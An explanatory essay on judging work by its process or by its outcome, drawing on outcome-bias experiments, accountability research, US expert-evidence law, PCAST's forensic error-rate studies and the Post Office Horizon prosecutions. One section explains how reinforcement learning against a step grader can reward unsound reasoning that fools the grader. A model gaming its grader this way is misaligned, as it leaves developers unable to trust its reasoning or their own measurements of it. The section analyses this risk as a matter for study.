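# Inspecting the process or judging the result: how courts, engineering certifiers and AI developers accept work

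## What can be inspected before work is accepted

People often have to decide whether to rely on work they did not do. A judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion, an aviation authority decides whether an aircraft may carry passengers, and a company decides whether to act on an AI system's calculation. They can inspect the result (outcome-based inspection) or how it was produced (process-based inspection). Most approval systems combine the two.

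Suppose an engineer has asked a language model to calculate how far a steel beam will bend under a given load. She can check the result by loading the beam and measuring the bend, or by comparing the model's figure with one a colleague has already worked out. She can check the steps by reading the calculation line by line for errors such as a wrong formula or unit. She can also review the method, which is the general procedure that produces calculations of this kind. For example, she can examine how the developer built the model or whether it uses a calculator program for arithmetic. Checking the result is outcome-based, while checking the steps and reviewing the method are both process-based. The two process-based checks can reach different conclusions, because a good procedure sometimes produces a faulty calculation.

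Aircraft certifiers make much the same distinction. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, separates evidence about the product, such as tests, from evidence about how it was built, such as the developers' qualifications and their adherence to coding standards.

The engineer can also give the model 500 beam problems with known answers and count its mistakes. If it gets 15 wrong, its measured error rate is 3%. This kind of test is called a black-box study. It measures how often an examiner or a system errs, without any inspection of how it reaches its answers.

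The measured error rate doesn't fit neatly under either inspecting the process or judging the result. It comes from checking answers to 500 other problems, without reading any of the reasoning. The engineer uses it to justify trusting the method, but her own calculation remains untested. The rate is useful only to the extent that her beam resembles the 500 test beams. If all of those were supported at both ends and hers juts out from a wall, the 3% figure may be of very little use to her.

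Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, use a deck of cards to explain when people can learn from past outcomes. Someone who doesn't know a deck's composition learns about its share of red cards by drawing from it, but would learn nothing if they knew it was an ordinary deck and put each card back. Learning also requires a run of similar decisions, because a single outcome is not enough. By the same reasoning, an error rate is most useful to someone who knows little about the method. However, a short run of successes supports only a modest claim, which matters a great deal for aircraft software.

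### What a second inspection adds

Checking the result can mislead because unsound reasoning sometimes gives the right answer. In an invented example, a system reasons soundly in 70% of its calculations. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 98% of the time, and unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time. The engineer first checks each answer, without error, and passes the right ones to an inspector who checks the steps. The inspector approves 95% of the sound work and catches some share of the unsound work.

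| Out of 1,000 calculations | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Right answer | 686 | 90 | 88% |
| Right answer, and approved by an inspector who catches 80% of the unsound work that remains | 652 | 18 | 97% |
| Right answer, and approved by an inspector who catches 40% of the unsound work that remains | 652 | 54 | 92% |

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Each inspection multiplies the odds that the work is sound by a ratio:

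odds after = odds before × (chance that sound work passes ÷ chance that unsound work passes)

The odds start at 7 to 3. A right answer multiplies them by 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3, which raises them to 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Approval from the better step inspector then multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, while approval from the weaker one multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The inspectors' ratios have to be measured on work that has already passed the answer check, because an inspector's record on all work can be quite different.

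Both inspectors in the table could have the same overall record. Of the 300 unsound calculations, 210 have wrong answers and 90 have right ones. An inspector who catches 204 of the 210 but only 36 of the 90 has caught 240 of the 300, or 80%. Someone who read only that overall figure would expect 97% assurance and get 92%. Such an inspector might notice that a final figure looks implausible and then work backwards to find the mistake. That is a sensible way to find errors, but it mostly finds the ones that the answer check had already stopped.

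The value of a second inspection depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. An inspector who caught every unsound calculation with a wrong answer, but none with a right answer, would have an overall catch rate of 70% and still be useless here. The share of sound work would fall slightly, to just under 88%, because the inspector would still reject 34 sound calculations.

Once the answer for this beam is known to be right, the soundness of the reasoning hardly matters unless the engineer wants to reuse it on a beam whose bend she cannot measure. If sound and unsound reasoning keep their 98% and 30% success rates on the new beam, the chance of a right answer there is 90% after the answer check alone, 96% with the better step inspector and 93% with the weaker one.

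### Outcome bias

A right answer is fair evidence of sound reasoning to someone who has not seen the reasoning. But people still count the outcome when judging a decision after they have seen everything relevant, which Baron and Hershey called outcome bias. They accepted that outcomes can properly inform someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew, but their experiments removed that justification by giving subjects all the information the decision-maker had.

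In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation itself. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave that decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, but those seven also gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

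The later experiments ruled out other explanations. In medical cases, subjects could suspect that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey switched to money gambles and told subjects that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. On a scale from 30 to −30, subjects rated a man's choice to turn down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. In another experiment, subjects predicted a physician's future competence after being told that somebody else had performed the operation. Good outcomes still raised the ratings, but only by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

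In the last experiment, each of 111 students imagined a partner who would draw cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version the partner drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary deck. A red card gave the partner a reason to stay with the unknown deck, and a black card gave a reason to leave it. The partner always switched, so the losing partner had chosen better. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winning partner decide for them and 1 became less willing. For the losing partner, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

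Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a large effect. Most of the Pennsylvania students who answered the question thought that outcomes should not count, but only 44 of the online participants leaned that way. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The bias itself looks solid, but the evidence that it affects even people who think outcomes should not count comes from rather small groups.

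None of these experiments involved checking a calculation. If the bias extends to that task, a step inspector who already knows that the answer is right will check the steps less strictly and miss exactly the unsound calculations that the answer check let through. The step inspector, who did better in the worked example, would then do worse than the answer checker. Hiding the answer from the step inspector would be an easy precaution.

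### People who answer for their process or for their results

Inspection also affects the people who expect it. Psychologists compare process accountability, under which people must justify how they reached a judgment, with outcome accountability, under which only the judgment's accuracy counts. In an influential 1996 comparison by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, participants judged other people's attitudes. Those who answered for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that the answers they called 70% likely were correct closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, which adds pressure but doesn't explain how to get one.

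Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed this and similar laboratory work. Most of it favoured process accountability. For instance, people who answer for their process invest less in projects that are already failing. But Patil and colleagues doubted that the results would transfer to real organisations. The experimenters had usually left "good process" undefined, so participants had to think broadly enough to satisfy an unknown critic. An employee who knows the approved procedure can follow it even if it is poor. Participants in the process groups also typically expected an interview about their thinking, which may have felt respectful, while several outcome groups were offered only a bonus for accuracy.

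The effect of process accountability also seems to depend on the kind of task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability improved judgment in the relatively simple tasks but not in the more complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a null result.

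*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no significant overall difference between the two. Outcome accountability did better in the six experiments with complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better in the three with simple tasks, by nearly a full one. This fits de Langhe's pattern, but the evidence is shaky. The results varied enormously even within each group. The list of studies also gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for a forecasting tournament and for the second run of a computer simulation whose first run had 44 and 46 people, which looks like a copying error. The meta-analysis leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their paper did not report the means and standard deviations needed for pooling.

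That forecasting tournament, whose results were published in 2017, is the most informative of the experiments because it lasted ten months and nobody knew the right answers in advance. A US intelligence research agency sponsored it. About 1,850 people gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned the main groups to be held accountable for accuracy, process, or both equally, and gave them all the same training in forecasting guidelines.

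The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that occurs, and so 25% to its not occurring, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Half of the process score came from counting behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and putting web links in written justifications. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the justifications were.

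When the organisers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the group accountable for both process and outcome scored 0.30, and the process group scored 0.33 (lower is better). The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. The difference among individual forecasters was slight, and it was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. But the process group wrote more persuasive justifications. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's.

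In every group, people who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them made the least accurate forecasts. The guidelines may have captured only part of what good forecasters do, and the outcome group may have been freer to discover the rest. The frequency of feedback may also have mattered, since forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month and process scores once a month. The tournament tested only one version of each scheme, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

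### Inspection as a gate and inspection as a reward

Language models raise the same issue more sharply, because developers use inspection to build them. A model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists both rewards derived from preferences and objectives that depend on a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Many models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. Outcome supervision bases the reward only on whether the final answer is right, while process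 supervision also rewards individual steps of the trace, often using a second model trained to score them.

An inspector who checks the steps of an engineer's calculation before it is accepted does so once, and approves or rejects the calculation without changing it. When an AI developer uses the same inspection as a reward in training, each verdict changes the system that will produce the next calculation.

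This can help a lot. If training raised the share of sound reasoning in the worked example from 70% to 90%, a right answer alone would give 97% assurance, the same as adding the better step inspector at the gate. But that inspector also approves 20% of the unsound work that reaches the right answer, and during training this approved work gets the same reward as sound work. If it is easier to produce than sound reasoning, training will make it more common, and the 80% catch rate measured on the model's earlier work will no longer hold.

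The tournament's process score carried a similar risk. The organisers chose behaviours that had predicted accuracy in years when nobody earned points for them. They did not tell the forecasters the exact formula, so crude padding with web links probably does not explain the process group's poor results. Secrecy gives less protection with a language model. Even if the model has no access to the formula, rewards over many thousands of attempts steer it towards whatever scores well, including anything the grader mistakes for good work.

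A developer who has used one inspection as a reward can still keep another out of training and use it to decide what to accept. If the engineer's model trained on her 500 beam problems, its error rate on those problems will be misleadingly low, so she needs to test it on new ones. Similarly, if a step inspector's verdicts went into the reward, someone has to measure its catch rate again on the trained model's calculations, especially unsound ones that reach the right answer.

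## Expert and forensic testimony in US courts

A US judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert usually cannot check the expert's conclusion. If a witness says that a chemical caused a man's cancer, or that a particular pistol fired a bullet, the court has no known answer to compare it with. The judge rarely has training in the field, and weighing the opinion against the other evidence is the jury's job. So the judge reviews the expert's method and whether the work done in the case supports the conclusion.

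The side offering the expert must persuade the judge that the opinion is reliable, which is easier than showing that it is correct. Two experts who contradict each other can both pass, and the jury then chooses between them. (English law has long put the burden the other way round for computers, presuming that they worked properly unless there is evidence that they did not.)

### From the method to the conclusion

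Before 1993, some federal courts used the *Frye* test, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony* also calls the "general acceptance" test. It admitted a scientific technique only if the relevant field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Court made trial judges gatekeepers and suggested what they might consider:

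- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how experts use it
- whether the field generally accepts it

The Court wrote that the judge must focus "solely on principles and methodology," not on the conclusions they generate. But the error rate, which is on the Court's list of factors, comes from checking conclusions in other cases. A judge could therefore consider how often a technique had been wrong before, but was not supposed to consider whether the expert's conclusion in the current case looked wrong.

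The Court softened that distinction in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after injections of massive doses. Animal experiments are a standard method in toxicology, so his lawyers argued that the trial judge had wrongly objected to the experts' conclusions instead of their method. The Supreme Court replied that conclusions and method "are not entirely distinct from one another" and that a judge may find too great a gap between the data and the opinion.

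A judge who doesn't know the right answer can still use an expert's conclusion as evidence of how carefully the expert worked. The rule-makers' notes, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), give the example of an expert who claims to follow professional standards but reaches a conclusion that others in the field would not. The judge may then suspect that the expert did not apply the method faithfully. The odds rule from the engineer's beam calculations applies here too. If careful work rarely produces such a conclusion and careless work often does, the conclusion lowers the odds that the work was careful. This reasoning also counts against an expert who is right before the rest of the field.

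*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's role from scientists to all experts, including those who rely on experience. A minivan's tyre had blown out, killing a passenger. An engineer looked for four signs that the owner had run the tyre underinflated or overloaded, and reasoned that if fewer than two were present, a defect must have caused the failure. The Court accepted that inspecting a tyre by sight and touch could be reasonable in general, but still upheld the exclusion of his testimony because he had not shown that his method could determine why this particular tyre failed. The tyre was badly worn and had poorly repaired punctures, and he could not say whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

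### Rule 702 after the 2023 amendment

The rule-makers wrote these requirements into Rule 702 in 2000 and tightened the wording in 2023. The side offering a qualified expert must now show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or decide a fact
- (b) the testimony has enough facts or data behind it
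- (c) the expert worked from reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the facts of the case

The "more likely than not" standard already applied before 2023, but many courts ignored it. They treated insufficient data or a misapplied method as a weakness for the jury to weigh, not a reason to exclude the testimony. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an engineer applied a method properly, and that a reasonable jury could decide either way. Those courts would let the jury hear the engineer's testimony, even though the rule requires the judge to exclude it.

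Part (d) used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. The new wording focuses on the opinion itself. For example, an examiner may follow every step of a fingerprint comparison and then tell the jury that the method never errs, a claim those steps cannot support.

Forensic science prompted this change. Daniel Capra, the rules committee's reporter since 1996, describes its origins in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). In 2016, Eric Lander, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), called him. The council was preparing a critical review, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), and Lander wanted the committee to publish standards for forensic testimony in an official note. Capra explained that a note has to accompany a change to a rule, so Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in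 order to issue one.

Capra then drafted a separate rule for forensic experts, which would have required empirical studies of the method's accuracy and proof of the examiner's proficiency. He numbered it 707, the same number as a later, unrelated draft rule on AI output. The committee rejected Capra's rule, partly because nobody had a good definition of "forensic". It also rejected a ban on experts overstating their conclusions, although Capra had found that forensic experts did so in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban and offered its own guidelines on testimony instead. Some committee members also feared endless arguments over words such as "definitely".

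The compromise was a small change to part (d), which allowed the addition of a note that forensic experts who use subjective methods should avoid claiming absolute certainty, and that judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

Appeals courts have since applied the amendment. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on about $20 million in damages. An expert had testified that earlier licensees agreed to a particular royalty rate, but the judges read the licences and concluded that they did not support that claim. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a doctor who blamed a man's cancer on the weedkiller Roundup without reliably ruling out obesity as a cause. It held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

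It is hard to say how well this gatekeeping works. A judge can read a licence but cannot tell from two fingerprints whether the examiner is right. Counting exclusions would not settle the matter, because an excluded opinion may have been right. Capra also writes that most courts have kept to their precedents on forensic evidence despite similar criticisms from PCAST and the National Academy of Sciences.

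### Why PCAST wanted black-box studies

Forensic comparison is one of the few areas of expert testimony where the truth sometimes emerges years later. By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 people in the United States, many of whom had been convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that the bureau's examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope. Nine pairs, or 11%, came from different people.

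PCAST examined methods that compare features of a crime-scene sample with those of a sample from a suspect or a suspect's belongings. It distinguished foundational validity, meaning that studies have shown that a method can be reliable, from validity as applied, meaning that the examiner used the method reliably in the case. It meant these to correspond to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

The evidence needed to show that a forensic method is reliable depends on how much judgment the method involves. In ordinary analysis of one person's DNA, laboratory protocols define each step precisely, so scientists can measure the accuracy of each step separately. Fingerprint examiners also follow a procedure, known as ACE-V: analysis of the crime-scene print, comparison with a known print, evaluation, and verification by a colleague. But the procedure doesn't specify which features to mark or how much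 similarity is enough. Some examiners require eight or twelve matching features, while others set no minimum. Confirming that an examiner completed all four stages therefore doesn't show how often examiners who follow the procedure are wrong.

The firearms examiners' professional association had an even emptier standard. Its "theory of identification" allows an examiner to conclude that two marks have a common origin if they are in "sufficient agreement", which in effect means that the examiner is convinced a different origin is extremely unlikely. PCAST called this circular.

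Examiners usually pointed to their experience instead. But experience makes people more accurate only if they find out when they are wrong, and in casework the true source is usually unknown. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. That rate is correct only if the bureau knew of every mistake. PCAST did not find certification, written protocols and codes of ethics convincing either, since pseudoscientific disciplines have them too.

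PCAST concluded that a subjective method needs black-box studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose source the researchers know. The samples should resemble those in real cases, and people with no stake in the results should run the studies. PCAST also wanted more than one study, by separate groups. The most important figure is the false-positive rate, which is how often examiners declare a match between samples from different sources.

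### The fingerprint studies

By 2016, researchers had completed only two suitable black-box studies of fingerprint comparison. In one, an FBI study published in 2011, each of 169 examiners judged 100 pairs of prints from a collection of 744. The researchers made the non-matching pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million prints for lookalikes. The examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of non-matching prints, or 1 in 604.

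The Miami-Dade police study, completed in 2014, used non-matching prints that weren't chosen for their similarity, which should have made them easier to tell apart. Yet examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24. The researchers suspected that 35 of these were clerical errors but couldn't be sure. Without them, the rate would be 1 in 137. PCAST included the suspected clerical errors because researchers should not drop errors after seeing the results, and because a clerical error can also lead to a wrongful conviction.

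PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper end of the plausible range as well as the best estimate. If a method's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When 75 of the FBI study's examiners judged some of the pairs again about seven months later, they made no false identifications in 476 conclusive comparisons. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.63%, or about 1 in 160, so the true error rate could still be meaningful. A similar calculation that allows for the observed errors gives upper bounds of 1 in 306 for the original FBI study and 1 in 18 for Miami-Dade.

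The gap between the two studies' false positive rates greatly affects how much an identification proves. Suppose other evidence has narrowed the possible sources of a print to 100 people, all equally likely, and an examiner identifies one of them. The odds that this person left the print were 1 to 99 before the examination. Even if examiners never miss a true match, the identification multiplies those odds by at most 604 at the FBI study's rate, which raises the chance to about 86%. At the Miami-Dade rate, the chance is about 19%, and someone watching the examiner work could not tell which rate to use.

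PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, provided juries heard about both studies. A separate survey had found that mock jurors estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 5.5 million.

### Firearms and bite marks

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. They scored nearly perfectly in many studies, but most of those studies had a serious design flaw. In four of them, examiners matched fired bullets or cartridge cases to a small set of guns that always included the right one. An examiner could succeed by picking the closest match, but in a real case the right gun may be missing. Examiners made 2 false matches in 10,230 answers across the four studies. When researchers at Miami-Dade included two samples whose gun was not in the set, 165 examiners made 4 false matches among 192 conclusive answers about those samples,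 or about 1 in 48.

By 2016 only one firearms study met PCAST's standards. In it, the Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory, gave each of 218 examiners 15 comparisons, ten of which involved different guns. The examiners made 22 false identifications in 1,443 conclusive answers about different guns, or 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. PCAST judged that one unpublished study was not enough to establish that the method was valid, and left it to the courts to decide whether to admit such evidence.

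PCAST was much more critical of bite-mark analysis. When 38 certified analysts looked at photographs of 100 injuries, they agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion. In an Australian study of six bite-mark images, the most experienced dentists tended to disagree most about whether a mark came from human teeth. In each of two studies that tested whether certified analysts could identify the source of bite marks made in pigs' skin, the analysts wrongly matched about one in six. PCAST advised against spending significant money trying to rescue the method.

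### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, and the error rate depends heavily on how researchers treat those answers. PCAST left them out of its error rates because a jury normally hears from an examiner who reached a conclusion. It gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Counting the inconclusive answers would give that method a 1% error rate, even though every match it reported was false.

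Some critics, including the psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, go further and argue that an inconclusive answer can itself be an error if the evidence was good enough for a decision. Others reply that an examiner who declines to decide has not accused anyone. PCAST's counts give very different percentages for non-matching samples under the three approaches:

| Study | Leaving out inconclusive answers | Counting them as acceptable | Counting them all as errors |
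|---|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprints | 0.17% | 0.15% | 11% |
| Miami-Dade fingerprints | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32% |
| Ames firearms | 1.5% | 1.0% | 35% |

The last column overstates false accusations, since some samples are too poor to judge. But the other two columns can make examiners who know they are being tested look more accurate than they are. An examiner who avoids hard comparisons in the study but decides similar ones in casework will make more false identifications in casework than the study suggests. To find out how much this matters, researchers need to record how difficult each comparison is.

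Later studies have not settled the dispute. In a larger firearms study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, published in 2023, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The false-positive rate was about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. But about two-thirds of the answers on bullets from different guns were inconclusive, and leaving them out raises the false-positive rate for bullets to about 2%. In a fingerprint study published in 2025, 156 examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and one examiner made most of them. This result supports the FBI's low figure more than Miami-Dade's high one.

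### The Justice Department's objections

On the day PCAST published its report, the Justice Department complained that PCAST had ignored many suitable studies. PCAST invited everyone to submit them, and 26 parties replied, citing more than 400 papers. According to PCAST's follow-up (2017), the Department eventually said it had no further studies to offer. Several forensic organisations argued that a method could be valid without such testing, but none proposed another way to establish its accuracy.

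In a longer reply in 2021, the Department of Justice disputed that only black-box studies can establish error rates and that all of PCAST's design criteria are compulsory. It also denied that forensic comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. It argued that measurement produces quantities, while an examiner compares patterns by eye and reports a category such as "source identification".

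Errors still need to be counted, even if the point about measurement is right as a matter of definition. They can be counted because two bullets either came from the same gun or did not. A home pregnancy test also reports a category, and people wouldn't trust one whose makers had never checked how often it was wrong.

The Department of Justice's legal argument was stronger. *Kumho Tire* and the notes to Rule 702 allow experts to rely on experience, so a court can admit testimony that PCAST would call scientifically unproven. However, the notes also require such experts to explain why their experience is a sufficient basis for the opinion. That is difficult for firearms examiners who have rarely learned whether their conclusions were correct. The Department had a practical reason to reply, because several federal and state courts had begun citing PCAST when they limited firearms testimony.

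Another objection is that the black-box studies tested examiners working alone, while laboratories have a second examiner verify at least some conclusions. The Department believed that the FBI's verification would have caught an error rate as high as Miami-Dade's. It also suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which would turn 1 in 24 into about 1 in 560. That works only if their mistakes are independent. If the same smudged prints confuse both examiners, the second will miss many of the first one's mistakes.

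Some evidence suggests that verification helps. Five of the six false identifications in the FBI study involved pairs that a large majority of examiners had correctly excluded. In Miami-Dade, second examiners looked at 15 of the 42 false identifications and repeated none of them, calling 13 exclusions and 2 inconclusive. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. But many laboratories verify only identifications, so the second examiner knows what the first one concluded. In a 2006 experiment, Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the pair was a notorious FBI mistake. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

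### Whether this examination was done properly

The mistake in that experiment came from a real case. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, but it was wrong. The first examiner had originally marked seven points on the crime-scene print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. Knowing that fingerprint comparison has a low average error rate would not have revealed these changes, but a record of what the examiner marked before seeing Mayfield's print could have.

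In a 2015 study, FBI scientists found that fingerprint examiners changed their marks on the crime-scene print in more than 90% of identifications after seeing an apparently matching print. Some of those changes may be corrections, but an examiner who finds new features because they appear in the suspect's print is using circular reasoning.

For validity as applied, PCAST said that fingerprint examiners should document their analysis before looking at the known print and record any later changes separately. They should disclose whether they knew other facts about the case that might have influenced them, and other scientists should be able to review their notes. The print being examined must also be similar in quality to those in the black-box studies, just as an engineer's beam must resemble the beams she tested.

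These checks still don't show that the examiner is good at the job, and an average error rate can be badly misleading. In the first Ames firearms study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Together, those five made about 50 comparisons of different guns and got roughly 40% wrong. The other 213 made 2 false identifications in more than 2,100 such comparisons. A jury told that firearms examiners have a 1.5% false-positive rate would trust those five far too much and the others too little.

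PCAST therefore wanted each examiner to take regular proficiency tests with known answers, but the existing tests were a weak guide to examiners' ability. The head of the leading US testing company had said publicly that the forensic community prefers easy tests. Examiners also usually know when they are being tested, which a laboratory can avoid by slipping test samples into ordinary casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center was already doing this with its firearms examiners in 2016, and PCAST hoped that other large laboratories would do the same within five years. PCAST did not think courts could require these blind tests yet, because nobody had worked out how to run them everywhere.

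## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The presumption in English law that computers work properly greatly harmed subpostmasters, the self-employed agents who run local post offices. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, software that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself.

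### How a shortfall became evidence of theft

Horizon recorded a branch's sales, payments and cash deliveries, and calculated how much cash the branch should have. The subpostmaster or an auditor then counted the cash. Suppose Horizon's figure was £30,000 and the count came to £22,000. A recount could confirm the £22,000, but the branch had no independent record to check the £30,000 against. If the software had wrongly added £8,000, the shortfall would look the same as a theft.

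The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls, and many paid from their own savings. Others signed accounts stating that the cash was all there, because they could not keep trading until the accounts balanced. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

Software that rarely fails can still cause injustice on this scale. In an invented example, 12,000 branches close their accounts once a month, and the software produces a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 40 a year, about a quarter of all shortfalls are false, although the software handles 99.99% of accounts correctly. A jury that hears only the 99.99% figure will be far too confident that the money is missing.

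### Section 69 and its repeal

When Horizon arrived, English law still had a safeguard against faulty computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer document was admissible as evidence of what it stated only if the side relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

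The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed repealing section 69 in a 1995 consultation and recommended it in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or came from data entered incorrectly, which section 69 did not address. Computers were also becoming too complicated for anyone to certify fully, and a party relying on someone else's computer might be unable to prove how it had been working. The Commission concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose".

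In its place, courts would apply a rebuttable presumption that a machine had been in order, which the other side could defeat with evidence. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the University College London security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, quotes the Commission asking how realistic it was to expect such evidence from defendants who knew nothing about how the machine worked. The Commission answered that courts would demand very little from these defendants, and that nobody would be convicted merely for lacking evidence they had no way to obtain. Most of the people it consulted agreed. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect the next year.

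The Commission's first reason left out the kind of error that mattered most for subpostmasters, in which a program turns correct data into a plausible but wrong figure. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission also disregarded expert advice and relied on sources it had misunderstood or misrepresented.

### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

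A defendant first had to suspect a specific fault, but Horizon's bugs rarely produced an error message in the branch. Most subpostmasters saw only a shortfall they could not explain, and the prosecution treated that shortfall as proof of a loss.

To go further, the defendant needed records from inside the system:

| Record | What it could have shown | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Known error log and fault reports | Whether a bug could cause this kind of shortfall | Fujitsu |
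| Audit data, including keystrokes | What the subpostmaster had actually entered | Fujitsu, which supplied extracts to the Post Office on request |
| Remote-access records | Whether Fujitsu staff had changed the branch's accounts | Fujitsu |

The error log helps reviewers assess the method because it covers faults in Horizon generally. The audit data and remote-access records let someone check the steps behind one branch's figures. But as Bentham's Gaze points out, people outside an organisation are unlikely to know which records exist, so they cannot ask for them.

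The Post Office had a legal duty to disclose material that undermined its case, but it failed to do so. Without that material, the presumption stood. The Law Commission had expected courts to make allowance for defendants who could not inspect the computer system, but the courts did not.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet in Surrey, got further than most defendants in challenging Horizon. She had her own computer expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon records. The prosecution told the jury that she would have noticed a real computer problem. In October 2010 the jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Around the time of her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had made the accounts of about 60 branches appear to balance when they did not. Their meeting notes, which Misra's lawyers never saw, included a warning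 that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures.

### What the High Court found in 2019

The records came out in a civil case that about 550 subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. The Post Office first disputed that the known error log existed, then called it irrelevant, and finally argued that it was Fujitsu's to disclose. Eventually experts for both sides examined thousands of log entries and fault reports.

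In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. He called the original version, which branches used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff had been able to add or change a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

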